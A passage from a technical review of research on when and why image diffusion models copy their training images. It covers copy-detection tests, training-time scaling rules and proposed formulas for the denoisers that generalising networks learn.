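The method also works on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a large released model that generates images from text prompts. Verma and colleagues compared the divergence with and without the prompt for 500 prompts known to trigger memorised images and 2,000 others. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other prompts, the test detected 52.6% of the memorised ones before cycling and 86.6% after 60 cycles. An existing detector that needs no cycling detected 83.8%, but separated the two groups better when all thresholds were considered together.

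### How much a sample reveals about its training set

If a model had learned the true distribution, its samples would not depend on its training set. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measure departures from this ideal with "model information", the mutual information between a generated sample and the model that produced it. If training is deterministic, this is also the information a sample carries about the training set.

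To estimate it, they train several models on independent training sets and compare their denoisers. In the x + σz form, the information is

I = ∫ E[‖D(y, σ) − D̄(y, σ)‖²]/σ³ dσ,

where D is the denoiser of the model that generated the sample and y is a noisy version of that sample. D̄ averages the denoisers of all the models, weighted by how likely each model is to have produced y. The integral runs over all noise levels. For memorising models it becomes infinite at zero noise, so Pai and colleagues stop slightly above zero.

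The experiments used four models for each setting, two to form the average and two to evaluate the difference. In a check on pictures of clothing, ten models gave nearly the same estimates. On ImageNet subsets of 10 to 100,000 pictures, the information was high while the models copied and fell as copying disappeared. Just after copying stopped, the samples were new but blurred, and their quality improved only with more data, a difference that counting copies would have missed.

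A low value of the information I limits copying. Pai and colleagues prove that the average share of copies exceeds the share expected from models trained on other data by at most √(1 − exp(−I)), or about ten percentage points when I = 0.01.

However, high information does not establish copying. For a model that only estimates the covariance of Gaussian data from N examples with d coordinates, Pai and colleagues find an information of about d²/(4N) when N is much larger than d. For CIFAR-10's dimensions and 50,000 examples, this is 47, which is enough in principle to identify one training set among e⁴⁷. The limit on copying is then almost 100%, although the model stores only a covariance and copies nothing.

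The estimate also stays above zero when all the models use the same training set, because estimation errors and random differences between training runs contribute to it. On large datasets, it levels off near this nonzero value while image quality is still improving.

The tests answer different questions, and each has a characteristic false reading:

| Test | What it detects | Typical false reading |
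|---|---|---|
| Error on training and unseen images | Overfitting at a given noise level | A gap suggests copying when the samples are new |
| Distance from the exact empirical denoiser | How closely the network fits the minimiser of its loss | A large distance at low noise suggests generalisation in a network that copies |
| Count of near copies | Copies in ordinary samples | A zero count suggests that the network has stored nothing |
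| Swapping denoisers | Noise levels at which copying is decided | The chosen boundaries look like natural ones |
| Score divergence | Contraction around stored images | Smoother generated images look memorised |
| Cyclic denoising | Stored images that ordinary sampling rarely reaches | A stable image that matches no training example looks like a copy |
| Model information | Dependence of samples on the training set | Differences between training runs look like dependence on the data |

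## Predicting when a model will start to memorise

A diffusion model trained for long enough on few enough images will copy them. Anyone planning a training run would like to know in advance how long the model can train before this happens. That time depends on the number of training examples, the size of the model, the learning rate and the number of noise draws per example.

### Good samples come early and copies come later

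In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets, a standard convolutional design for image denoisers, on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. At 40 points during each run, they generated 10,000 images, compared them with unseen faces using the Fréchet inception distance, and counted copies by the one-third rule.

For a network with 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The network produced no copies until later, at a point that depended on the size of the training set. When Bonnaire and colleagues plotted the share of copies against the number of steps divided by the number of training images, the curves rose together at about 300 steps per image.

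By this rule, the network trained on 1,024 faces should start copying at about 307,000 steps. After 190,000 steps it produced no copies, and its distance was 35.1. After 1.62 million steps, 47.2% of its output was copies.

The two times coincide at about 330 images, since 330 × 300 is about 100,000. With fewer images, this network starts to copy before its samples are good, so stopping early cannot give samples that are both good and new. Above that size, the safe period grows in proportion to the training set.

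The training loss gives an earlier warning. At a noise level of about σ = 0.14, the errors on training and unseen faces were nearly equal at first, then separated some time before copies appeared. The time at which they separated was also proportional to the number of images. Alessandro Favero, Antonio Sclocchi and Matthieu Wyart independently found the same proportionality in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025).

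When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, for sets of 128 to 512 images, the step at which copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images. Each image appeared once per step, so a larger set needed more views of each image before copying began. Differences in repetition alone therefore do not explain the rule, although they could have explained it for training with 512 images per step. In that case, doubling the training set halves how often each image appears, and at 300 steps per image each one has appeared about 154,000 times regardless of the size of the set.

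### Why fitting single images takes longer

The training loss is an average over n examples. A change to the network that improves its output for only one example lowers only one of the n terms, so its gradient is about n times smaller than that of a change that improves the output for all of them.

Suppose gradient descent learns a fraction 1 − exp(−τ) of the component in the shared direction and 1 − exp(−τ/n) of the component in a direction specific to one example. At τ = 5, the network has learned 99% of the shared component, but only 0.5% of the specific component when n = 1,000 and 0.05% when n = 10,000.

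Bonnaire and colleagues worked this out exactly for a random-features network, whose score is, up to constant factors,

s(y) = A φ(Wy).

Here W is a fixed random matrix, φ applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to each coordinate, and training adjusts only A. The clean data are Gaussian, and each noise level has its own network. Because the score is linear in A, the loss is quadratic in A, and gradient descent learns along each eigenvector of the features' covariance matrix at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue.

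When the number of features p exceeds the number of examples n, and both are much larger than the number of coordinates d, the eigenvalues fall into three groups. One of their experiments had d = 100, n = 3,200 and p = 6,400:

| Group of eigenvalues | Number | Time to learn | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | d = 100 | Does not depend on n | Falls on training and new data alike |
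| Middle | n = 3,200 | Proportional to n when p is much larger than n | Falls on training data, rises on new data |
| Smallest | p − n − d = 3,100 | Irrelevant | None |

The analysis covers the losses and the distance from the true score, but not the sampler. It therefore explains when overfitting starts. The evidence that overfitting leads to copies comes from the image experiments.

The proportionality also held for a network with about 102,000 parameters trained on two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions. It held both for gradient descent with momentum, which the face experiments used, and for Adam, which is used to train most diffusion models. Both times were far shorter with Adam, measured in training steps.

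### Extrapolating to a million faces

Suppose we train the 4-million-parameter network on one million greyscale faces, with the same optimiser and batch size. At 300 steps per image, copying would start after 300 million steps, 3,000 times as many as the network needs to produce good samples. Bonnaire and colleagues took about 50 hours to run 2 million steps on two H100 graphics cards. At that speed, the network would produce good samples after about two and a half hours and start copying after about ten months.

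A million faces is thirty times more than the largest set tested, which had 32,768, and the rule was already inaccurate for that set. It predicted that copying would start at 9.8 million steps. The errors on training and unseen faces should have separated before then, but they were still close after 11 million steps. The rule seems to err on the safe side for large sets by predicting copying too early, perhaps because the network was too small to store so many faces.

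The figure of 300 also depends on the setup, and a wider network or a different optimiser would change it. It marks the point where the curves rise, so the network could copy a few images sooner. Duplicated images could also be copied earlier. By the gradient argument, an image that appears 100 times in a set of a million has 100 times the usual weight, so the network might begin to copy it after 3 million steps instead of 300 million.

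A team could measure its own constant by training on a small random subset until copies appear, then scale the number of steps with the size of the full set. The pilot run has to use the same network, optimiser, learning rate and batch size as the full run.

### Model size

Wider networks produce good samples sooner, but they also start copying training images sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues varied the width W of their U-Net from 16 to 64, which raised the number of parameters from 1 million to 16 million. Good samples appeared after about 3,000,000/W steps. Copying began after a number of steps proportional to n/W, where n is the number of training images. At W = 32 it began after 300 steps per image, which implies about 9,600n/W steps for other widths.

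W cancels in the ratio of the two times, so a larger model has the same relative margin. However, a training schedule copied from a smaller model may train the larger one past that margin.

Marion and Wu found an effect in the same direction on CIFAR-10 with networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger networks began to overfit sooner, but they also reached better quality before that point. Shrinking a model to prevent copying therefore lowers the quality it can reach, and shortening the training is the better remedy.

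A model's size may also limit whether it can memorise. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, by Sam Buchanan and colleagues (2025), studies how much capacity memorisation requires when the data come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. A model too small to store every example can use its parameters to store some of them or to describe what they have in common. As the training set grows, storing a fixed number of examples reduces the average loss by less, so describing what the examples have in common becomes the better use of the parameters.

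Pixel counts from the face experiments are consistent with this. The 1,024 faces contain about 1 million pixel values, fewer than the network's 4 million parameters, and the network copied many of them. The 32,768 faces contain about 34 million pixel values. The comparison is crude because images compress well and a copy does not have to be exact.

Bonnaire and colleagues looked for the smallest training set with which a model produced no copies at three stopping times: when samples first became good, after three times as many steps, and after eight times as many. This minimum size rose with each later stopping time, and at the first it was roughly the same for all three network widths. If capacity alone set the minimum, it would not change with further training and would rise with the number of parameters. For networks of this size, training time mattered more than capacity. Architecture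 can restrict what a network learns in other ways, for example by letting each output pixel depend only on nearby input.

### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate, the size of each training step, can keep gradient descent from settling at a solution. If a single parameter w has the loss λw²/2, where λ is the curvature, a step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. So w approaches the minimum only if λ is below 2/η. With η = 0.01, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature is above 200.

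Yu-Han Wu, Pierre Marion and colleagues applied this argument to diffusion models in *Taking a Big Step* (2025). The minimum that corresponds to memorisation is typically sharp, meaning it has high curvature, so a large learning rate prevents convergence to it. This protection would last only while the learning rate stays high, and many training schedules lower it towards the end.

Marion and Wu later tested this and other predictions on CIFAR-10. They varied one setting at a time, using 2,048 to 16,384 training images, 16 to 128 images per step and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0004. They took memorisation to start when the losses on training and test images separate, which happens before the model first copies a training image. They measured quality by the best match to real images before that point.

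| Increase in | Start of overfitting | Best quality before it |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Model size | Sooner | Better |
| Images per step | Sooner, in inverse proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | Sooner, but less than in proportion | Better |

A larger learning rate thus leaves more room between useful learning and overfitting. The highest rate Marion and Wu tried was close to the point where training breaks down. They point out that the sharpness argument does not fully explain the benefit, because the argument concerns where training ends and they measured the benefit during training.

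Marion and Wu's result for batch size disagrees with that of Bonnaire and colleagues. If the start of overfitting depends on n divided by the batch size, a network that sees the whole training set at every step should overfit after the same number of steps for every n. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to n in that case. The choice of optimiser does not seem to explain the difference, since the test with Adam on Gaussian clusters also used the whole set at every step. The reason may be that Marion and Wu used much smaller batches, where the random choice of images has more influence on each step.

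Until this is settled, changing the batch size requires a new pilot run. Small batches and a high learning rate seem safer for quality, at least for U-Nets on CIFAR-10.

### Noise draws per example

The formula for the empirical denoiser assumes that the loss averages over every possible noise vector. A real training run uses a finite number, and with too few of them the training loss does not force the network to copy the training data.

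Suppose that near a training image x₁, the denoiser maps a noisy input y to x₁ + J(y − x₁), where J is a matrix of slopes. It returns x₁ for every nearby input only if J is zero. Returning x₁ for a single noise vector z requires only that Jz = 0, which fixes J in one direction. With m fixed noise vectors, J remains free in at least d − m directions, where d is the dimension of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so at least 3,072 noise vectors are needed to force all the slopes to zero.

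Anand Jerry George, Rodrigo Veiga and Nicolas Macris found in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) that memorisation depends on the number of draws as well as the number of examples and features. They showed that, with unlimited draws, a random-features network can memorise only if it has more features than training examples.

More noise draws also have a benefit. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) explains that averaging over the noise acts like a penalty on large weights. This smooths the peak in test error that random-feature networks otherwise show when the number of features is close to the number of examples. Reusing a few fixed noise vectors would weaken the tendency to copy training examples, but the network could then fit those particular vectors. The theory gives no clear reason to abandon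 the usual practice of drawing new noise at every step.

With that practice, the number of draws grows with training time. When copying began in the face experiments, each image had appeared with about 154,000 noise vectors spread over 1,000 noise levels, or about 150 per level. The network shares what it learns between neighbouring levels, so the count per level understates how tightly the draws constrain it. A longer run has both more gradient steps and more noise draws, so an ordinary run cannot separate their effects.

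The accounts are compatible in principle. Capacity determines whether the network can represent a copying solution, and the noise draws determine whether that solution is the one that minimises the loss. The learning rate affects whether gradient descent can converge to it, and the number of examples determines how long that takes. The accounts differ in how they explain runs that end without copies, because a network that has not had time to copy looks the same as one that never could. Longer training distinguishes the two, since only the first will eventually copy.

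### A vanishing training loss without copies

In the very wide networks that Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analyse, the training loss can fall almost to zero long before copying begins. The networks' weights barely change during training, so they behave like kernel regression, which predicts by comparing an input with the training examples. The theory assumes that a separate model is trained at each noise level.

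Training passes through three phases. The last column gives the expected squared error of the clean estimate per coordinate, when the data have variance 1 in every direction and the noise variance is also 1:

| Phase | Training time | Output for a new noisy image | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Proportional to d | The input, shrunk along the principal directions of the data | At least 0.5 |
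| Overfitted | A higher power of d | The average of the data | 1 |
| Memorising | Longer than any power of d | A single training image | 2 |

In the first phase, the network learns the covariance of the data, starting with the directions of largest variance. Its error on new images is lowest at a time proportional to d and then rises.

The rise occurs because the learned denoiser is a linear map M plus a separate bump around each training image x_i. At first M must both preserve the image and suppress the noise, so its best value is a compromise. As the bumps grow, they can supply the training images directly. The loss on a noisy training image x_i + σz is then zero if M is zero and the bump equals x_i. Gradient descent therefore drives M to zero, erasing the covariance the network had learned.

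A new image has no bump, so the denoiser treats the whole input as noise and returns the average of the data. Its error then equals the variance of the data. In the memorising phase, it returns the nearest training image, which is nearly unrelated to the correct one. The error is then about twice as large, because the variances of the two images add.

In the second phase, a bump affects the output only where the input has a large overlap with its training image. The sampler starts from random noise, and along its path the overlap with every training image stays at around 1/√d of that size, where d is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so the fraction is about 2%. The path therefore never comes near enough to a bump to be pulled towards a training image.

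Along such a path the denoiser is effectively linear. The sampler starts from Gaussian noise, and linear steps keep the distribution Gaussian, so the samples are Gaussian too. They depend on the training images only through the covariance. If every coordinate of the clean data were +1 or −1 at random, the generated coordinates would still follow a bell curve around zero. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for the first phase and the beginning of the second, and expect it to hold for longer.

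Real image models produce far more than Gaussian samples, so at least one assumption of the theory must fail for them. They learn new features during training, their convolution and attention layers use the spatial structure of images, and photographs may vary in relatively few ways. Real models also do not seem to show the huge delay that the theory predicts between overfitting and copying. In the CelebA run that Verma and colleagues followed, the first copy appeared after only twice as many steps as the first sign of overfitting. The order of events agrees with the theory, as do measurements of overfitting in networks that still generate new images, but the theory gives no usable estimate of the delay for a U-Net.

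According to the theory, stopping training at the lowest test error for each noise level does not always give the best samples. In an example with 720 coordinates and 800 training points, a training schedule with a higher test error came a little closer to the true distribution when the sampler also stopped slightly early.

### Quality can fall and recover during training

Based on the theories of Bonnaire and colleagues and Favero and colleagues, Marion and Wu expected generated images on CIFAR-10 to get closer to the real ones until overfitting began, then move away from them. In a run with 2,048 images and 92 million parameters, the distance between generated and real images instead fell, rose and fell again.

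The same happened whether they compared the output with training images or test images, so ordinary overfitting cannot be the cause. During the rise, the network had a low training loss but generated images whose distribution was far from the real one. Marion and Wu suspected that the network was learning different noise levels at different speeds, but they found no clear pattern when they measured the loss at each level separately.

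They also noticed a similar rise and fall in the results of Bonnaire and colleagues for 1,024 faces, but did not see it in their own experiments on ImageNet. Its cause is unknown. Anyone who stops training at the first low point in the image-quality score may stop too early. Waiting for the second is risky without counting copies, because copied images also match the statistics of real ones.

### Does early stopping explain the absence of copies?

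Marion and Wu argue that the proportional rule largely explains why big diffusion models do not memorise, since memorising would take more training time than any reasonable budget allows. The rule has good support. Three groups have found it with different networks and data, and the gradient argument is a plausible explanation for it.

But the evidence for large datasets is indirect. Marion and Wu chose CIFAR-10 because they had trouble finding a setup that both gave reasonable images and memorised within a feasible training run. Copying did not appear on larger datasets, so they could not measure when it starts. Stopping training early would explain this, but so would networks that lacked the capacity to copy, or a learning rate that kept them away from the memorising solution. Early stopping is the simplest explanation for large models, but it has not been tested at their scale.

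The rule also describes an average over the training set, so it cannot predict which images a model will copy. Released models do copy some images, as the 500 prompts that Verma and colleagues used with Stable Diffusion illustrate.

### Isolated images are easier to copy

Merger and Goldt (2026) predict in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a model will copy images from sparsely covered regions of the data while still producing new images elsewhere. Their theory replaces the Gaussian bumps of the empirical denoiser with balls of fixed radius. If a random clean image falls within the ball around a given point with probability q, the ball contains nq of the n training images on average. When nq is large, the model can average many neighbours. When nq is far below 1, the ball is probably empty, and any probability the model assigns nearby has to come from isolated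 training images.

With 10,000 training images and q = 0.01, a point has about 100 neighbours. With q = 0.00001, it has 0.1 on average and about a 90% chance of having none. In very high dimensions, q differs so much between regions that the change from averaging to copying becomes abrupt.

To test the prediction, Merger and Goldt trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 subsets of 1,000 or more images. They measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The networks copied isolated images more often, and the difference shrank as the training set grew. The change was gradual, unlike in the theory.

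The networks also copied more varied classes more than uniform ones. Pictures of aeroplanes and ships resemble one another more than pictures of cars and trucks do, probably because of their blue backgrounds, and the networks copied them less. On CelebA, faces with hats were more varied than faces without, and the networks copied them more. When Merger and Goldt mixed handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, the digits were more uniform and the networks copied them less.

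Part of this trend may come from how they counted copies. Under the one-third rule, a sample at distance 2 from its nearest training image counts as a copy if the next nearest is at distance 10, as it might be for an isolated image, but not if it is at distance 5, as in a more crowded region. Merger and Goldt applied the same measurement to test images and found almost no trend, so isolation alone does not produce the effect. But test images are rarely close to any training image, so they are an imperfect check on generated samples that are close to one.

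Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by examining the network's weights in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*. They analyse a two-layer network on clustered data and find solutions in which each cluster has its own block of weights. The block contains the main directions in which the examples vary if the cluster has many examples, and the example itself if it has only one. A network trained on five CelebA faces had recognisable faces in its weights, while one trained on 10,000 had learned common patterns of variation.

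The proof requires the average vectors of any two clusters to point more than 90 degrees apart. At most d + 1 vectors in a d-dimensional space can meet this condition, so it is very restrictive when every image forms its own cluster. Zhang and colleagues report similar structure in experiments that do not meet the condition.

For someone preparing a dataset, these results suggest checking unusual images first, and adding more images of the same kind if copying them would do harm. Duplication is known to increase copying, and near-duplicates also make a region look densely covered when it contains only one distinct image. Removing them before measuring coverage avoids this error. Training less at middle noise levels, as Dodson and colleagues did, reduces copying without changing the dataset.

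### Captions and other conditions

Many image models receive a condition along with the noise, such as a caption or a low-resolution picture to sharpen. If every training image has a unique condition, the condition identifies the image. The empirical denoiser then gives that image all the posterior weight at every noise level, even when the noisy input carries almost no information. The network can therefore copy training images by learning which image goes with each condition.

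Kim and Lee analyse this case for random-features networks and Gaussian data. When a condition reveals more about its image, the training loss is lower at any given width, and a narrower network can memorise.

They then trained U-Nets on 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces for 200,000 steps, with a low-resolution version of each face as the condition. With conditions of 8 by 8 pixels, copying began at smaller network widths than with coarser conditions. With conditions of 2 by 2 pixels, even the widest network, of width 128, hardly copied. According to the rule from unconditional faces, a network of that width would start copying at about 2.5 million steps. The comparison is loose because step counts depend on the optimiser and learning rate, but a rule measured without conditions may greatly overestimate the safe training time for a conditional model.

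Some of these copies are harder to judge than ordinary ones, because an 8 by 8 version of a face already determines much of the full picture. Even a perfect model would return something close to the original. Kim and Lee still count such a result as memorisation.

For new conditions, wide networks had a different fault, which Kim and Lee call malign generalisation. As the network grew, its samples followed the condition more accurately but varied less. In training, each condition always comes with the same image, whatever the noise, so the network learns to ignore the noisy input. In the random-features theory, an infinitely wide network given a new condition ignores the noisy input completely and returns a single estimate, as accurate as that of an ordinary regression of the image on the condition. The U-Nets still made some use of the noisy input, but faces generated from the same new 8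 by 8 picture were nearly identical.

Tests with new conditions can therefore miss copying. In all but one of the U-Net settings, fewer than 0.2% of the samples for new conditions were copies. The exception was the widest network with 2 by 2 conditions, which copied in 1.9% of samples for new conditions and 4.5% for training conditions. With only four pixel values, a new condition can lie close to one from the training set. An audit of a model that takes captions should include captions from its training data and generate several images for each new caption to check that they differ.

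## Describing what a model that generalises computes

A diffusion model that produces new images must use a different denoiser from the empirical one, and researchers have proposed several formulas for the denoiser it uses. They test a formula by running the sampler twice from the same starting noise, once with the trained network and once with the formula, and comparing the two final images pixel by pixel.

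The usual measure of agreement is r², the coefficient of determination. It equals 1 when the images are identical, 0 when the formula does no better than a uniform image with the same average value as the network's image, and is negative when the formula does worse than that. Even two networks that differ only in their random starting weights score below 1. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an r² of 0.85 between two such networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CelebA-HQ, a set of centred face photographs. The empirical denoiser scored −0.55 and 0.40 on the same tests.

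### Linear denoisers

The simplest formula uses only the mean and covariance of the training images. Let x̄ be the mean image, u_i the principal directions of the data and λ_i the variance along each. The denoiser is

D(y) = x̄ + Σ_i [λ_i/(λ_i + σ²)] (u_i·(y − x̄)) u_i.

Engineers call this the Wiener filter. It applies the shrinkage rule for Gaussian data separately along each direction. At σ = 1 it keeps 99% of the input along a direction with variance 100, but only 1% along a direction with variance 0.01. In photographs, the directions with high variance are broad patterns of light and colour, so the filter keeps these and removes fine detail along with the noise. The filter is the best linear denoiser for any data, and it computes the exact posterior mean when the data are Gaussian.

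Lukoianov and colleagues compared this filter with a trained network, the U-Net of Ho and colleagues without its attention layers. The filter reached an r² of 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 on the faces, far better than the empirical denoiser, although its formula contains no individual training image.

Binxu Wang and John Vastola found that trained networks are closest to linear at high noise. The data with two equally likely values, +1 and −1, show why. For y = 5 and σ = 5, the exact posterior mean is tanh(0.2) = 0.197, and the linear formula gives 5/26 = 0.192. For y = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the exact posterior mean is 0.96, but the linear formula gives 0.40. At high noise the best estimate depends almost entirely on the mean and covariance of the data, while at low noise it also depends on exactly where the data lie.

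Samples from a linear denoiser are also Gaussian and contain no sharp objects, so the formula cannot account for the later part of sampling.

A milder restriction lets the network add a nonlinear correction to a linear term, but only in r directions. George and Macris (2026), in *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, trained such networks on points from a sphere inside a D-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Raising r always lowered the training error. When there were more training points than D, the error on new data fell until r reached d − D, the number of directions that contain only noise, and then levelled off or rose. With fewer points, the training set missed some directions of real variation, and a low r did not prevent overfitting. The data were synthetic, so it is unclear how much the bottlenecks in image networks work this way.

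### Shrinkage in a basis adapted to the image

A nonlinear denoiser can choose different directions for each input. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) give evidence that trained networks do this. They first tested whether the learned function depends on the particular training images. They split a set of CelebA faces into two non-overlapping parts, trained a U-Net on each, and generated images with both from the same starting noise.

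With up to 100 faces in each part, each of the two networks copied its own training images, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 faces, the outputs were distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled no image in either part. With that many training faces, a network's errors on training and unseen faces were also practically equal at every noise level.

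In the tests by Emmerling and colleagues, shared noise alone made networks agree. It cannot explain the agreement here, because the networks trained on few faces disagreed under the same procedure. But agreement shows only that the result no longer depends on which images the network saw, and two networks of the same design could still share the same error.

To find out what the networks had learned, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the denoiser's Jacobian J(y). Their networks had no additive constants, so the output is exactly J(y) times y. If J(y) is symmetric, which is approximately true of trained denoisers, its eigenvectors e_k and eigenvalues λ_k give

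D(y) = Σ_k λ_k(y) (e_k(y)·y) e_k(y).

This has the same form as the linear filter, except that the directions and shrinkage factors depend on the noisy image. For the exact posterior mean, the posterior covariance is σ² J(y), where J(y) is the denoiser's Jacobian, so the expected squared error is σ² times the average sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. If the 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image add up to 100 on average, denoising reduces the expected squared error from 3,072σ² to 100σ².

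Shrinkage works best when a few directions contain most of the image, so the choice of directions matters. Suppose an image has a squared length of 100 and σ = 1. With the best shrinkage, the error in a component of size c is c²σ²/(c² + σ²). If the whole image lies along one direction, the error is 100/101, or about 1. If it is spread evenly over 100 directions, each direction contributes 0.5 and the total error is 50.

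In the trained networks, the eigenvectors were wave-like patterns that followed the contours of the image and filled its smooth regions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. Mathematicians already knew that a basis of this kind is nearly optimal for artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. On these images, the networks' errors were close to the best possible.

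They then trained networks on images that vary in only a few ways, for which a harmonic basis is not optimal. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only the directions in which such images can vary. The networks came close to this but also kept some wave-like components, which let extra noise through. Convolutional networks are therefore biased towards a harmonic basis even when it is not optimal for the data.

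The account has no r² to compare with the others, because its eigenvectors can be found only from the trained network. It also seems to apply only to certain network designs. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard U-Net with a diffusion transformer that needed the same amount of computation. After training on 100,000 images, the U-Net had wave-like eigenvectors. The transformer's eigenvectors were sparse and irregular, whether it was trained on 10 images or 100,000.

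*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) likewise finds harmonic patterns in convolutional U-Nets but not in transformers. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) reports similar patterns in a different kind of denoiser, based on sparse coding, which describes an image as a combination of a few learned elements.

The transformer of An and colleagues generalised at least as well as their U-Net. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, it had a smaller gap than the U-Net between its errors on training and unseen images, so a harmonic basis is not necessary for generalisation. The contrast between the two networks may also be smaller than it looks, because very different sets of eigenvectors describe almost the same function when several eigenvalues are nearly equal.

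### Averages of training patches

Another family of formulas keeps the posterior average over training images but restricts the input. The estimate for pixel q may depend only on a patch P of the noisy image around it. Write y_P for the noisy patch, x_{i,P} for the same patch of training image i, and x_{i,q} for that image's value at pixel q. The best estimate is then

D_q(y) = Σ_i w_i x_{i,q}, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖y_P − x_{i,P}‖²/2σ²).

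The only change from the empirical denoiser is that each pixel has its own weights. Different parts of an image can therefore draw on different training images.

A row of six pixels shows how this produces something new. Let the training set consist of one white row, with every pixel at 1, and one black row, with every pixel at −1. The patch for each pixel contains that pixel and its immediate neighbours. Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the sampler has reached

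(1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1).

The third pixel has the patch (1, 1, −1). Its squared distance is 4 from the white patch and 8 from the black one, so the white row gets e⁸ (about 3,000) times the weight of the black row. The estimate is therefore very close to 1. The same calculation gives an estimate close to −1 for the fourth pixel. Every pixel keeps its value, and the sampler ends at a half-white, half-black row that is not in the training set.

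The empirical denoiser compares whole rows instead. Both training rows are at a squared distance of 12 from this one, so the denoiser returns 0 for every pixel. The slightest imbalance between the training rows then sends the sampler to one of them.

Overlapping patches still have to fit together. A single white pixel between black ones would turn black, because (−1, 1, −1) is closer to the black patch. In this example, a row is stable if every run of one colour is at least two pixels long. The same two training images therefore give ten stable rows of six pixels and about 2.7 million stable rows of 32 pixels.

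*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) calls such results patch mosaics and derives the formula from two properties of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends mainly on nearby inputs, and the network applies the same weights at every position. The second property, translation equivariance, means the average should include patches from every position in the training images. With equivariance alone, a denoiser that sees the whole image can generate only shifted copies of the training images.

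The theory needs one fitted number for each noise level, the patch width, which shrinks as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli used the theory to predict individual outputs of small convolutional networks, with a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network on each of four datasets. A few fitted widths can't encode the content of hundreds of images, so this is strong evidence that these networks combine patches.

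The formula also reproduces a well-known fault of diffusion models, which sometimes generate figures with the wrong number of limbs. Late in sampling the patches are small, so nothing coordinates distant parts of the body. The formula matched a U-Net with self-attention less closely, with a median r² of 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The network generated more coherent objects where the formula produced a mosaic.

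Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, reached a similar formula by studying existing networks, two convolutional U-Nets and two transformers. On noisy CIFAR-10 training images, all four differed from the empirical denoiser mainly between σ = 0.3 and σ = 10, and in similar ways. Niedoba and colleagues also measured how strongly each output pixel of one U-Net responds to each input pixel. The patch that accounted for half of the response was 3 by 3 pixels at σ = 0.03 and 13 by 13 at σ = 30.

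They suggest that local averages are an easy way to get a low training loss. At very low noise, a small patch of a noisy training image is enough to identify the original image, so the local and whole-image averages agree. At very high noise, both are close to the average of all the training images. A network that learns only local averages therefore has a higher loss than one that learns whole-image averages mainly at intermediate noise levels. During sampling, however, the inputs are no longer noisy training images, and the two averages lead to different results.

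The patch formula denoises each patch at its own position and averages the overlapping results. In one version, the shape of the patch follows the measured response of a trained network. On CIFAR-10, the formula's images had an average similarity of 0.55 to those from trained networks, measured using features from a separate network designed to detect copied pictures. The average was 0.34 for both the empirical denoiser and the linear one. The patch formula's images had the right layout and colours but obvious flaws, because small errors from the middle of sampling built up.

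### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Lukoianov and colleagues argue that the locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images. If convolution caused it, transformers should not share it, since any patch in a transformer can attend to any other. The linear filter is a concrete example of their argument because it has no architecture.

For two neighbouring pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the filter's estimate of the first pixel at σ = 1 is 0.37 times that pixel's noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. When there is little noise, a pixel's own value is reliable and the neighbour adds almost nothing. Distant pixels have weaker correlations, so they matter only at high noise. The filter is therefore local and becomes more so as σ falls.

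On CIFAR-10, the response maps of a U-Net and a diffusion transformer resembled each other and the linear filter. On images of centred faces, a network's response near one eye extended to the other eye, as the correlations between those pixels would suggest.

Lukoianov and colleagues then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in the same place but in a random colour for each image, so that all the letter's pixels varied together. They trained a convolutional U-Net on these images. Once the noise was low enough for the letter to stand out, the response map took the shape of a W. Convolution therefore does not prevent a U-Net from learning long-range dependence when the data contain it.

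They also used the linear filter to choose the patches. For each output pixel, they kept every input pixel whose weight in the filter was at least 2% of the largest, and then averaged training images by their similarity on those pixels. This gave the best fit of all the formulas they tested:

| Formula | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
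| Linear filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Patches from the linear filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
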